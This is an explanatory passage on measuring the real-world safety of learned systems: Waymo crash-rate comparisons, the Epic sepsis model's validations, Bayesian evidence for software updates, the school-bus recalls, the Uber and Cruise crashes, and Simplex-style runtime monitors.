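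The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as these drivers, yet it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash in 200 miles. The RAND calculation has a similar problem, because the national death rate divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles.

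Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, published an earlier comparison in a peer-reviewed journal, at 56.7 million miles. Several possible confounders remain:

- Human crash rates on surface streets are highest between midnight and 4 am, according to a Waymo study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*. The mileage data behind the main benchmark are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the hour. If its cars do an unusual share of their driving at night, the benchmark is too lenient on human drivers.
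- Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. An empty car has nobody inside to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, so empty cars can't explain most of the difference.
- Waymo's cars are newer than most. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re made with Waymo, found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of recent models. The age of the cars therefore seems to matter little.

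The benchmark also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. This makes it the right comparison for estimating how robotaxis change the number of injuries in a city, but it doesn't show that they drive better than an attentive, sober person. Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data to calculate such a driver's crash rate. The record also doesn't measure the learned algorithm alone, because the cars can request help from remote staff.

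The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. For front-to-rear crashes the figures are 88 and 169, a drop of only about half. In many of these the robotaxi was probably the car in front, and its software has limited influence over whether the driver behind is paying attention.

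### An outside count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the account of each crash involving a driverless vehicle and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22 per cent met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met it in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers, and other vehicles ran into them 40 per cent less often, which fits the modest drop in front-to-rear injuries.

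The institute's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. For all police-reportable crashes, the rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different crashes and different years, and Waymo's weighting towards dense districts may account for some of the gap. The estimate of how much safer the cars are in San Francisco is therefore much less certain than the national one.

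IIHS made its own judgements about the crashes, but it had to rely on Waymo for the crash reports and the mileage. Every comparison so far has depended on the company for this data.

Even so, Waymo's cars have had far fewer crashes that injure people or set off airbags than average human drivers on surface streets in these cities. This difference is hard to attribute to hidden bias, which would have to distort the comparison about fivefold to cancel it. The finding that they also have fewer serious-injury crashes is similarly secure, although the estimate rests on about three events, so one bad month could change the percentage noticeably without changing the conclusion.

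It is not yet clear whether Waymo's driverless cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would kill about three people in 271 million miles, and a fleet with the same rate would have a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without a death. Waymo says that it has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately, and counts them together with serious injuries. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor comparison for city streets. Waymo's safety on freeways and in snow is also uncertain, because it has few driverless miles on freeways and its current cities get little snow. Even among airbag crashes, the difference between the 9 head-on collisions recorded and the 13 expected could easily be due to chance. Other companies don't publish the mileage needed to calculate their crash rates.

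### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Observation in service can also show that a product works worse than its developer believed. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, released a model that uses a patient's record to score the risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail, and it kills quickly if treated late. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the model. Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review).

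Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the stays, and the AUC was 0.63. The model raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all patients, as MedCity News (2021) reported, but missed about two-thirds of those with sepsis. It could have helped most where it flagged sepsis that doctors had missed, but these were only 7 per cent of sepsis cases. Epic had developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, so the poor performance was not due to a shortage of data.

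Part of the disagreement was about how to identify sepsis cases. Epic had used billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise about whether and when sepsis began. One of the researchers accepted in a University of Michigan statement, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that the company's analysis was not wrong on its own terms. The model also took antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so this input, like the brake light on the dashboard, could reflect a decision someone had already made.

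Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it over 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 and better than the 0.65 to 0.84 of the old version, which ran silently alongside. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. The score that achieved this ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a setting copied from another hospital could perform very differently. The study excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model has no reliable score for them. These patients made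 up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

Once a model is in use, its alerts can influence the records used to judge whether they were correct. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. Sepsis rates did not rise after the hospitals switched models, which is some reassurance. But if nobody noticed a patient's sepsis, the study would count that patient as not having it, and if the model had missed it too, the study would count its prediction as correct.

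Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the feedback by hiding the scores from staff while the second version ran on 198,494 encounters in and around Boston. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they applied. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. It was also 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and ranking those patients below the seriously ill raises a model's AUC a lot.

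Measured performance also depends on the unit of counting, as it did for a pedestrian detector scored by image or by encounter. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when each patient counts once, and 0.62 when every score counts. Counting every score is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding whether to act on a current alert. None of these evaluations measured whether using the model saves lives.

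### Giving credit for earlier evidence

RAND's calculation leaves out what engineers knew before the cars went on the road. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge by starting with a probability that the cars are safe and updating it as the miles accumulate. The standard version needs a probability for every possible death rate, but nobody has evidence that detailed. When the data contain few or no deaths, the result therefore depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

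Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor states only what they can defend, for instance 90 per cent confidence that the death rate is at or below an engineering target. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after accounting for the observed driving.

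Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the target, $\epsilon$, is a hundredth of the human death rate, $p$. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that the cars meet the target and wants to be 95 per cent confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. In the worst case consistent with this, the good cars only just meet the target, and the other 10 per cent of the probability sits at the human rate, where driving is slowest to expose a bad car. After $n$ miles without a death, the assessor's confidence is

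$$c = \frac{0.9\, e^{-\epsilon n}}{0.9\, e^{-\epsilon n} + 0.1\, e^{-pn}}$$

If $n$ is 69 million miles, cars that meet the target have a 99 per cent chance of driving that far without a death, and cars at the human rate have a 47 per cent chance. The death-free record is therefore about 2.1 times as likely if the cars meet the target as if they match the human rate. The odds that they meet the target started at 9 to 1 and are now 19 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent.

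The Bayesian method therefore requires 69 million miles where RAND's requires 275 million, but the two methods define confidence differently. RAND's confidence is the probability that a fleet that misses the target would fail the test, while the Bayesian confidence is the probability that this fleet meets the target. An assessor who starts with only 10 per cent confidence in the target needs 476 million miles under the Bayesian method, more than RAND's requires.

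The saving depends on how good the evidence is for the 90 per cent confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple, conventionally verified safety subsystem that stops the car and has no learned parts, together with the history of similar systems. That is a reasonable source for a nuclear shutdown system. But 90 per cent confidence in a hundredfold improvement is a lot to claim for a car in city traffic before it has driven on public roads, because a subsystem that stops the car still has to perceive the hazards it should stop for.

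The method also requires many more miles if there has been a death. To support a bound of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the same assessor needs about 186 million miles with no deaths and 3.9 billion with one. The assessor never specified how far below the target the death rate of good cars might be, so the method uses the worst case. After a death, the worst case is that good cars would be almost perfect. Such cars would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the cars are bad.

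### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the product doesn't change, but driverless cars get new software regularly. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough in the example, and the company replaces it with version B. If B is certain to be no worse than A, all of A's miles count as evidence for B. Zhao and colleagues calculate that with 99 per cent confidence that B is no worse, B needs 19 million more miles without a death. With 80 per cent confidence it needs 170 million, far more than A needed, because B is supported only by a weak comparison with A, whereas A had its own engineering evidence.

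Past a certain point, a longer record for A makes it harder to establish confidence in B. An extremely long run without a death suggests that A may be exceptionally safe, and a successor could easily be less safe than that. The method then gives more weight to the possibility that the update made a very safe car worse.

At Waymo's recent pace of roughly 4 million miles a week, the fleet would take about five weeks to drive 19 million miles and about ten months to drive 170 million. Injuries are a much faster check. At its average rate the fleet would have two or three injury crashes a week, while a release as bad as an average human driver would have about 15. A serious decline in everyday driving should therefore be obvious within days of a full release, but an update that makes only a rare kind of fatal crash more likely could go unnoticed for years.

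Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software releases, because each release has too few to assess separately. The pooled results have been stable. In December 2025, at 170 million miles, Waymo claimed 92 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes, as Hawkins reported in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, and six months and 100 million miles later the figure was 95 per cent. But pooling can hide changes. An earlier count had 34 airbag crashes in the first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. Subtracting those from the latest total leaves about 46 in the next 200 million, or 0.23 per million. The rate has roughly halved, but the software can't account for all of the fall, because the mix of cities also changed and Waymo sometimes revises its counting methods. Worse safety performance in the newest release would be just as hard to see in the total.

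One precaution is to release an update to a few cars first and extend it to more as miles without failures accumulate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes recent work that combines this with conservative Bayesian inference, so that the fleet is small while confidence is low. The sepsis model presents a different difficulty, because each hospital that retrains it has in effect its own version, so a good record in Cleveland is only indirect evidence about the version in Ann Arbor.

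### What the reports leave out

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, under a Standing General Order. It doesn't require them to report mileage, so the public can calculate crash rates only for Waymo. The reports also need extensive cleaning. IIHS removed hundreds of duplicates, then discarded about a quarter of the remaining crashes because the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred. Until a change in 2025, scraping a car's underside on the way into a car park counted as a crash. The change makes the reports more like police records, but counts from before and after it are not directly comparable, and a fall in minor crashes after 2025 may partly reflect reduced reporting. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every account by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

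The comparison omits some kinds of harm. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police records would not list an untouched vehicle either. This treats both sides of the comparison fairly, but if a robotaxi braked for a shadow and caused two other drivers to collide without touching it, Waymo would not count the crash. Crash rates also exclude incidents in which robotaxis block a fire engine, as happened in San Francisco.

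Companies' internal logs contain more, but assessors can still misread them. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that decides, many times on each journey, whether to let the car's plan go ahead or to intervene. Their invented log of 50,000 decisions contains two false alarms and two missed dangers. A coarser log might record only four failures without separating the two types, although four missed dangers would be far worse than four false alarms. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors who try to use such coarse data cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Even with a detailed log, if the monitor brakes and nothing happens, somebody has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise to tell whether the braking was a success or a false alarm.

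If a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting a child, the mile still counts as safe in the statistics. People discovered this behaviour in Waymo's cars by looking at individual incidents.

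## Investigations of individual incidents

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm, a small hinged stop sign, when they stop to let children on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, cameras in Atlanta and Austin recorded Waymo robotaxis driving past buses with their signals on. Waymo says the cars hit nobody, but two federal agencies opened investigations. NHTSA, the regulator, can press a company into a recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines why an event happened and can only recommend changes. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the NTSB's investigation to take 12 to 24 months.

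### From one video to a recall

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta, to the right of a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered briefly right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front, and drove away along the full length of its left side. On the way, it passed children who were getting off the bus.

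NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October on the basis of this single media report. It already thought that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week and people had filmed only one incident. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office sent Waymo an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), which mentions 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. In one of them, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

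Waymo filed a recall on 10 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 units of the company's fifth-generation driving software. No car went to a garage, since Waymo owned them all and had already installed new software. The company explained the behaviour as follows:

1. The software has features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. These features were not new.
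2. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.
3. After the change, a car that was waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car then drove on to get out of the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

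On this account, a change to one part of the software altered the behaviour of another part that had not been changed. The new predictions might even have been better on average. A wrong prediction about a bus does no harm until the car acts on it, so a test that only scored predictions against recorded traffic could easily have missed the problem. This was a closed-loop problem, because the car's own decision to stop put it where it then calculated that it was in the way.

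A closed-loop test could have found the fault. The requirement is unusually easy to write for the whole car: once stopped for a bus with active signals, it must stay stopped until the signals are off. Engineers can simulate a parked bus, vary the road layout and the length of the stop, and check whether the car moves. By the zero-failure rule, about 300 runs would probably expose a fault that appears in one in 100 encounters. The recall report does not describe the tests that the August release had to pass.

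Koopman's argument is awkward for Waymo whether the fault was old or new. If it was old, Waymo either didn't know about it or didn't act on it until outsiders complained. If it was new, it got through validation, and the safe miles driven by earlier software were a poor guide to how the new release would treat school buses. The recall report supports the second explanation, but it is Waymo's own analysis. The natural check would be to run the software from before and after August on the same recorded encounters. NHTSA had asked a week before the recall, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), for complaints going back three years and for every relevant design change since March 2020. This information should also help to establish when the behaviour began.

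### Two definitions of the defect

The earliest event that Waymo traces to this mechanism also dates from 22 September. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's monitoring detected the event, but the company connected it to the August release only later. It is unclear whether this was the Atlanta event, because the recall report names no city and the descriptions differ. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the mechanism. On 30 October, an internal safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release, and the cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo links 12 traffic citations to the mechanism, all from 25 September to 14 November.

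The school district soon concluded that the correction had failed. Waymo had written to it on 5 November that updates were in place, but Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports that the district counted five incidents after that letter. These five are weak evidence that the correction failed, because the rollout only began on 5 November and some of the cars may still have had the old software. Later incidents are stronger evidence. The district's total had risen to 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and the latest incident happened on 12 January, eight weeks after the last car received the update.

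The dispute arises partly from two different definitions of the problem. In the recall report, Waymo defines the defect by its mechanism, which is that the software prioritised keeping clear of other vehicles over waiting for the bus. The remedy reverses that priority and makes some other changes to how the cars treat school buses. In its information request, NHTSA defines the problem by what the car does, which includes passing a school bus at any time while its stop arm is out, whatever the cause.

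Engineers need the first definition because they can't correct a mechanism they haven't identified. But a company can remove one mechanism completely and still have cars that pass school buses, and a child crossing the road is in the same danger whichever mechanism is at work. The regulator's definition is therefore better for deciding whether the problem is over.

### A remote helper answers "No"

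The incident of 12 January 2026 seems to be such a case. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it, partly from video. At about 7:55 on a clear morning, a bus stopped in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

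The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, a person in Novi, Michigan, who advises the company's cars. While the car waited, another car overtook it and passed the bus. The agent replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles had passed the bus, and there was no crash.

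If the human agent's answer set the car moving, the November correction could have worked as designed and made no difference. The car did stop, and the software sent the agent the right question, but the system as a whole, including the human agent, failed. The design question is what the software should do when an agent's answer conflicts with what the car's cameras record. The NTSB has not published how the software interpreted the stop arms, what the agent could see, or how long the agent looked.

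Tests of the driving software alone would not reveal that an agent in Michigan might misread a scene. Waymo could test for this by showing agents recorded scenes with known answers and counting their mistakes. It could also simulate an agent who gives the wrong answer and check whether the car still waits. On 3 December, nearly six weeks before the incident, NHTSA asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses, including the criteria by which the software or the agent decides that a car may proceed.

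### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier remedy was adequate, and it can lead to a new or wider recall. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the filing, in which NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents". NHTSA states that a majority of those it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the remedy. The agency will also look for the causes of these later incidents. It keeps the total confidential and lists only eight citations from the Austin school district.

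Waymo replied that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre (2026) adds in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that the company will answer NHTSA's questions and favours more discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time.

The two statements can both be true because NHTSA counts incidents and Waymo counts citations. A violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and somebody else decides to issue one. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

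NHTSA's "majority" shows that the correction did not end the behaviour, but not that it had no effect. The faulty release was on most of the fleet for about nine weeks, while almost a year had passed between the correction and the query. As an invented example, suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks and 30 in the following 30 weeks of school. Sixty per cent would have come after the correction, yet the weekly number would have fallen from 2.2 to 1. If the fleet was driving twice as far each week by then, the number per mile would have fallen by more than three-quarters. The real rates could have risen instead. Publicity may also have led people to report incidents they would previously have ignored.

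Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses both before and after the correction, in one case after a remote agent gave a wrong answer. The explanation for the autumn incidents is specific and plausible but rests on Waymo's analysis. Nobody has publicly explained the later ones as a group. Their causes could include more wrong answers from agents, remnants of the old mechanism, failures to recognise the signals, or something nobody has suggested. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause for any of the Austin incidents. It is separately investigating a collision on 23 January 2026, in which a Waymo car struck a 9-year-old crossing the road in a school zone in Santa Monica.

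Waymo's decisions while the causes were unknown deserve as much attention as the software. The school district asked the company to stop driving during the hours when school buses were running, and it refused. Koopman notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to route around the buses. In 2026 Waymo handled a different problem more cautiously. A recall document from NHTSA (2026) describes cars that failed to deal properly with freeway construction zones, in some cases because the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes. Such a restriction doesn't depend on a correct diagnosis, which is a considerable advantage when the first diagnosis may be incomplete.

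### Tempe, 2018

The first pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving test car happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 mph. In its 2019 final report, the NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data.

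| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other object | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other object, alternating | Nowhere and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
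| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian from more than 100 metres away, but whenever her classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. An object with only one known position looks stationary. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second crosses a 3.5-metre lane in two and a half seconds, so a continuous record of her positions would have shown steady movement towards the car's lane, however the software classified her. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

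Even 1.2 seconds before impact, the car did not brake. Because of false alarms, Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay in which the software held back emergency braking while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. If the car had immediately braked at 7 m/s², the software's limit, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 18 mph, ignoring the time brakes take to build up. Even after the delay, the software was designed only to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually if it could no longer avoid a collision.

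The failure began in the software's internal procedure and became fatal because Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and the operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor. The NTSB's page *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the software's limitations, the company's safety culture and government policy on testing among the issues examined.

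Prior testing could almost certainly have found this. Moving a dummy with a bicycle across a test track, away from any crosswalk, would have been enough to exercise both the tracking problem and the delay. Testing classification accuracy on separate images would have been far less useful, because it could show several wrong labels without revealing that each change of label erased the object's tracking history. But the track test required someone to think of the scenario, and Uber's specification omitted it. Under ISO 21448, which covers vehicle hazards that arise without a malfunction, this was an insufficiency of specification at least as much as one of performance.

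Uber later ran revised software on the sensor data logged during the crash, and the new version classified Herzberg correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact. This is direct evidence that the changes addressed this crash, but much weaker evidence about other crashes, because Uber's engineers knew which case they had to fix. The replay also becomes an open-loop test from the moment the new software would have braked, because the recorded data does not reflect the effects of that braking.

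### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging the pedestrian underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report, published in January 2024, includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

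Exponent found that the car's software had detected the collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. The software was programmed to pull out of traffic after many side impacts. It had also lost track of the pedestrian, although a camera on the left side of the car recorded the pedestrian's legs throughout. The misclassification was the simplest kind of behavioural failure, a wrong output for a given input, and it led to a second injury because it triggered the pull-over response.

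The rule was sensible, because a car that stops in a traffic lane after a minor collision creates a hazard, and robotaxis had already blocked roads in San Francisco. Waymo's features for keeping clear of priority vehicles had a similar purpose, and in both cases software meant to keep traffic flowing moved a car that should have stayed where it was. Uber's delay was likewise meant to prevent needless braking. When reviewing such features, engineers could ask what would happen if each one acted on a wrong classification. They would not need to predict how the classification might go wrong.

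Ordinary scenario tests may not have caught Cruise's problem, because few people would have thought to simulate one car throwing a pedestrian under another. A more general requirement might have exposed it, such as requiring the car to stay still after any impact until the software or a person has established where everyone nearby is. Engineers could test that with a dummy placed partly under a stationary car, without imagining how a person might get there.

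The case also involved a disclosure problem unrelated to the technology. Cruise had clear logs and, by the next morning, video of the dragging, but for a time only the company knew what the logs contained. Its staff tried to play the video in meetings with officials, but the internet connection was poor, and they didn't mention the dragging aloud. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and in 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA.

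### From a mechanism to a rate

One well-documented event can prove that a mechanism exists. After the Tempe crash, nobody could reasonably maintain that a flickering classification was harmless. But one event gives little information about how often a mechanism causes harm. If a fleet has had one event of some kind, the usual 95 per cent interval for the number to expect over the same distance runs from 0.025 to 5.6, a range of more than 200-fold. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, since people investigate an event because it happened, and nobody chose the distance in advance.

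When Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. How much the mechanism behind such a collision matters in practice depends heavily on how many cars share it. A small fleet might not have another for years, but at the roughly 4 million miles a week that Waymo now drives, the same rate would produce one every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

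An incident rate calculated from the school bus citations means very little. Waymo received 12 citations over about seven weeks, when its cars were driving some 2 million miles a week, or around one citation per 1.2 million miles. Most of those miles were nowhere near a school bus, and Koopman attributes the number of reports from Austin mainly to the enforcement cameras on its buses. In Atlanta, someone had to see an incident for it to be reported.

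A useful rate would divide the number of times a car wrongly passed a stopped school bus by the number of stopped school buses it met. NHTSA asked Waymo for the latter figure for each vehicle. Without it, comparisons with human drivers are guesswork. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally, and Koopman reports that the company considers its cars better than human drivers in this respect. He roughly estimates that they may be ten times worse. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, so human drivers evidently don't set a high standard, but one incident isn't enough to determine whether Waymo or Koopman is right.

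### What the records have to contain

The bus cameras in Austin could show that a car had passed a stop arm, but not whether its software had failed to detect the bus or had calculated that the car was in the way. Investigators need the car's internal records to determine that. NHTSA asked Waymo for video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after, synchronised with the paths the software had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users. If Waymo's explanation of the autumn incidents is right, these records should contain a prediction about the bus or another priority vehicle that led the car to move. The agency also asked for video of any remote assistance and for the exact software version in each case, which is needed to tie an incident to the August release.

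Such records are informative because the software has separate stages that produce intermediate results. Investigators in Tempe could read the sequence of labels because Uber's software assigned a label before it predicted a path. Some newer driving models use a single network to turn camera images into a planned path, and may produce no labels to log. Koopman expects such end-to-end systems to struggle with rare situations that have their own rules, such as a school bus extending its stop arm, though he doesn't claim that this caused Waymo's incidents. After an incident with such a model, the log might contain only the images and the path. Investigators would then have to replay altered versions of the scene, for example with the stop arm removed or the bus a few metres further away, and infer from changes in the path what the model had responded to.

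## Monitors that check the algorithm while it runs

The predictions and planned paths that investigators read after a crash were already in the car beforehand, so another component could have checked them in time to act. A runtime monitor, which is separate from the learned algorithm, makes such checks and can override the algorithm or restrict its outputs. The main reason for having one, given in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), is that no evidence from before release can guarantee that a system will only behave in ways its developers anticipated. If the monitor and its fallback are simple enough to verify, much of the safety argument can rest on them instead of on the learned algorithm.

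### A learned controller with a verified fallback

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on critical machines without endangering them. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. In a car it might work like this:

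1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as holding the current speed.
2. The monitor calculates where the car could be by the next check if it carries out that command.
3. If the safe controller could still prevent a crash from there, the monitor lets the command through.
4. Otherwise the safe controller takes over and brakes.
5. The learned controller gets control back when a release condition is met, for instance when the gap has widened again.

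The safe controller can be a few lines of conventional code, or a network small enough for a verifier to handle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the proof does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers don't have to repeat it when they retrain that controller. This is a big advantage for learned algorithms, because retraining otherwise weakens most of the earlier evidence.

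Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. Suppose the fallback fails once in 1,000 uses. If the learned controller needs the fallback every hour, the car will have a failure about every 1,000 hours. If it needs the fallback once in 1,000 hours, the car will have a failure about every million hours.

### The last moment to brake

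The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. No controller can prevent a crash once a car is two feet from a wall at 100 mph. The switching rule therefore has to use the car's stopping distance, including the distance it travels before the brakes take effect.

Let the car's speed be $v$, the delay $\tau$ and the braking $B$. In the worst case, the learned controller is accelerating at its maximum rate $a$ until the brakes respond. The monitor must switch when the distance to the obstacle falls to

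$$d = v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2B}$$

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) on a dry road, and can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s². Braking starts after a delay of half a second, which includes the time between checks. During the delay the car covers at most 10.4 metres and reaches at most 21.5 metres per second. It then needs up to 28.9 metres to stop, so the switching distance is 39.3 metres. A rule that left out the delay would switch at 25 metres, and a car accelerating fully during the delay would hit the obstacle at about 15 metres per second.

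On a wet road with braking of 5 m/s², the switching distance is 56.6 metres. A monitor that can't detect whether the road is wet has to assume that it is, so it will intervene when nothing is wrong. For example, a careful driver on a dry road might start braking 53 metres from the obstacle, at a gentle 4 m/s², and stop 3 metres short of it. The dry-road rule never interferes with this stop, but the wet-road rule takes over before the driver starts to brake.

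Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe the same limitation in general terms: how freely the learned controller can act depends on how tightly engineers can certify the set of states from which the fallback recovers. Their method recalculates that set for the current conditions and chooses among several fallbacks. In their experiments with path tracking for mobile robots, the system stayed safe when they injected faults and when it used a controller trained by imitation.

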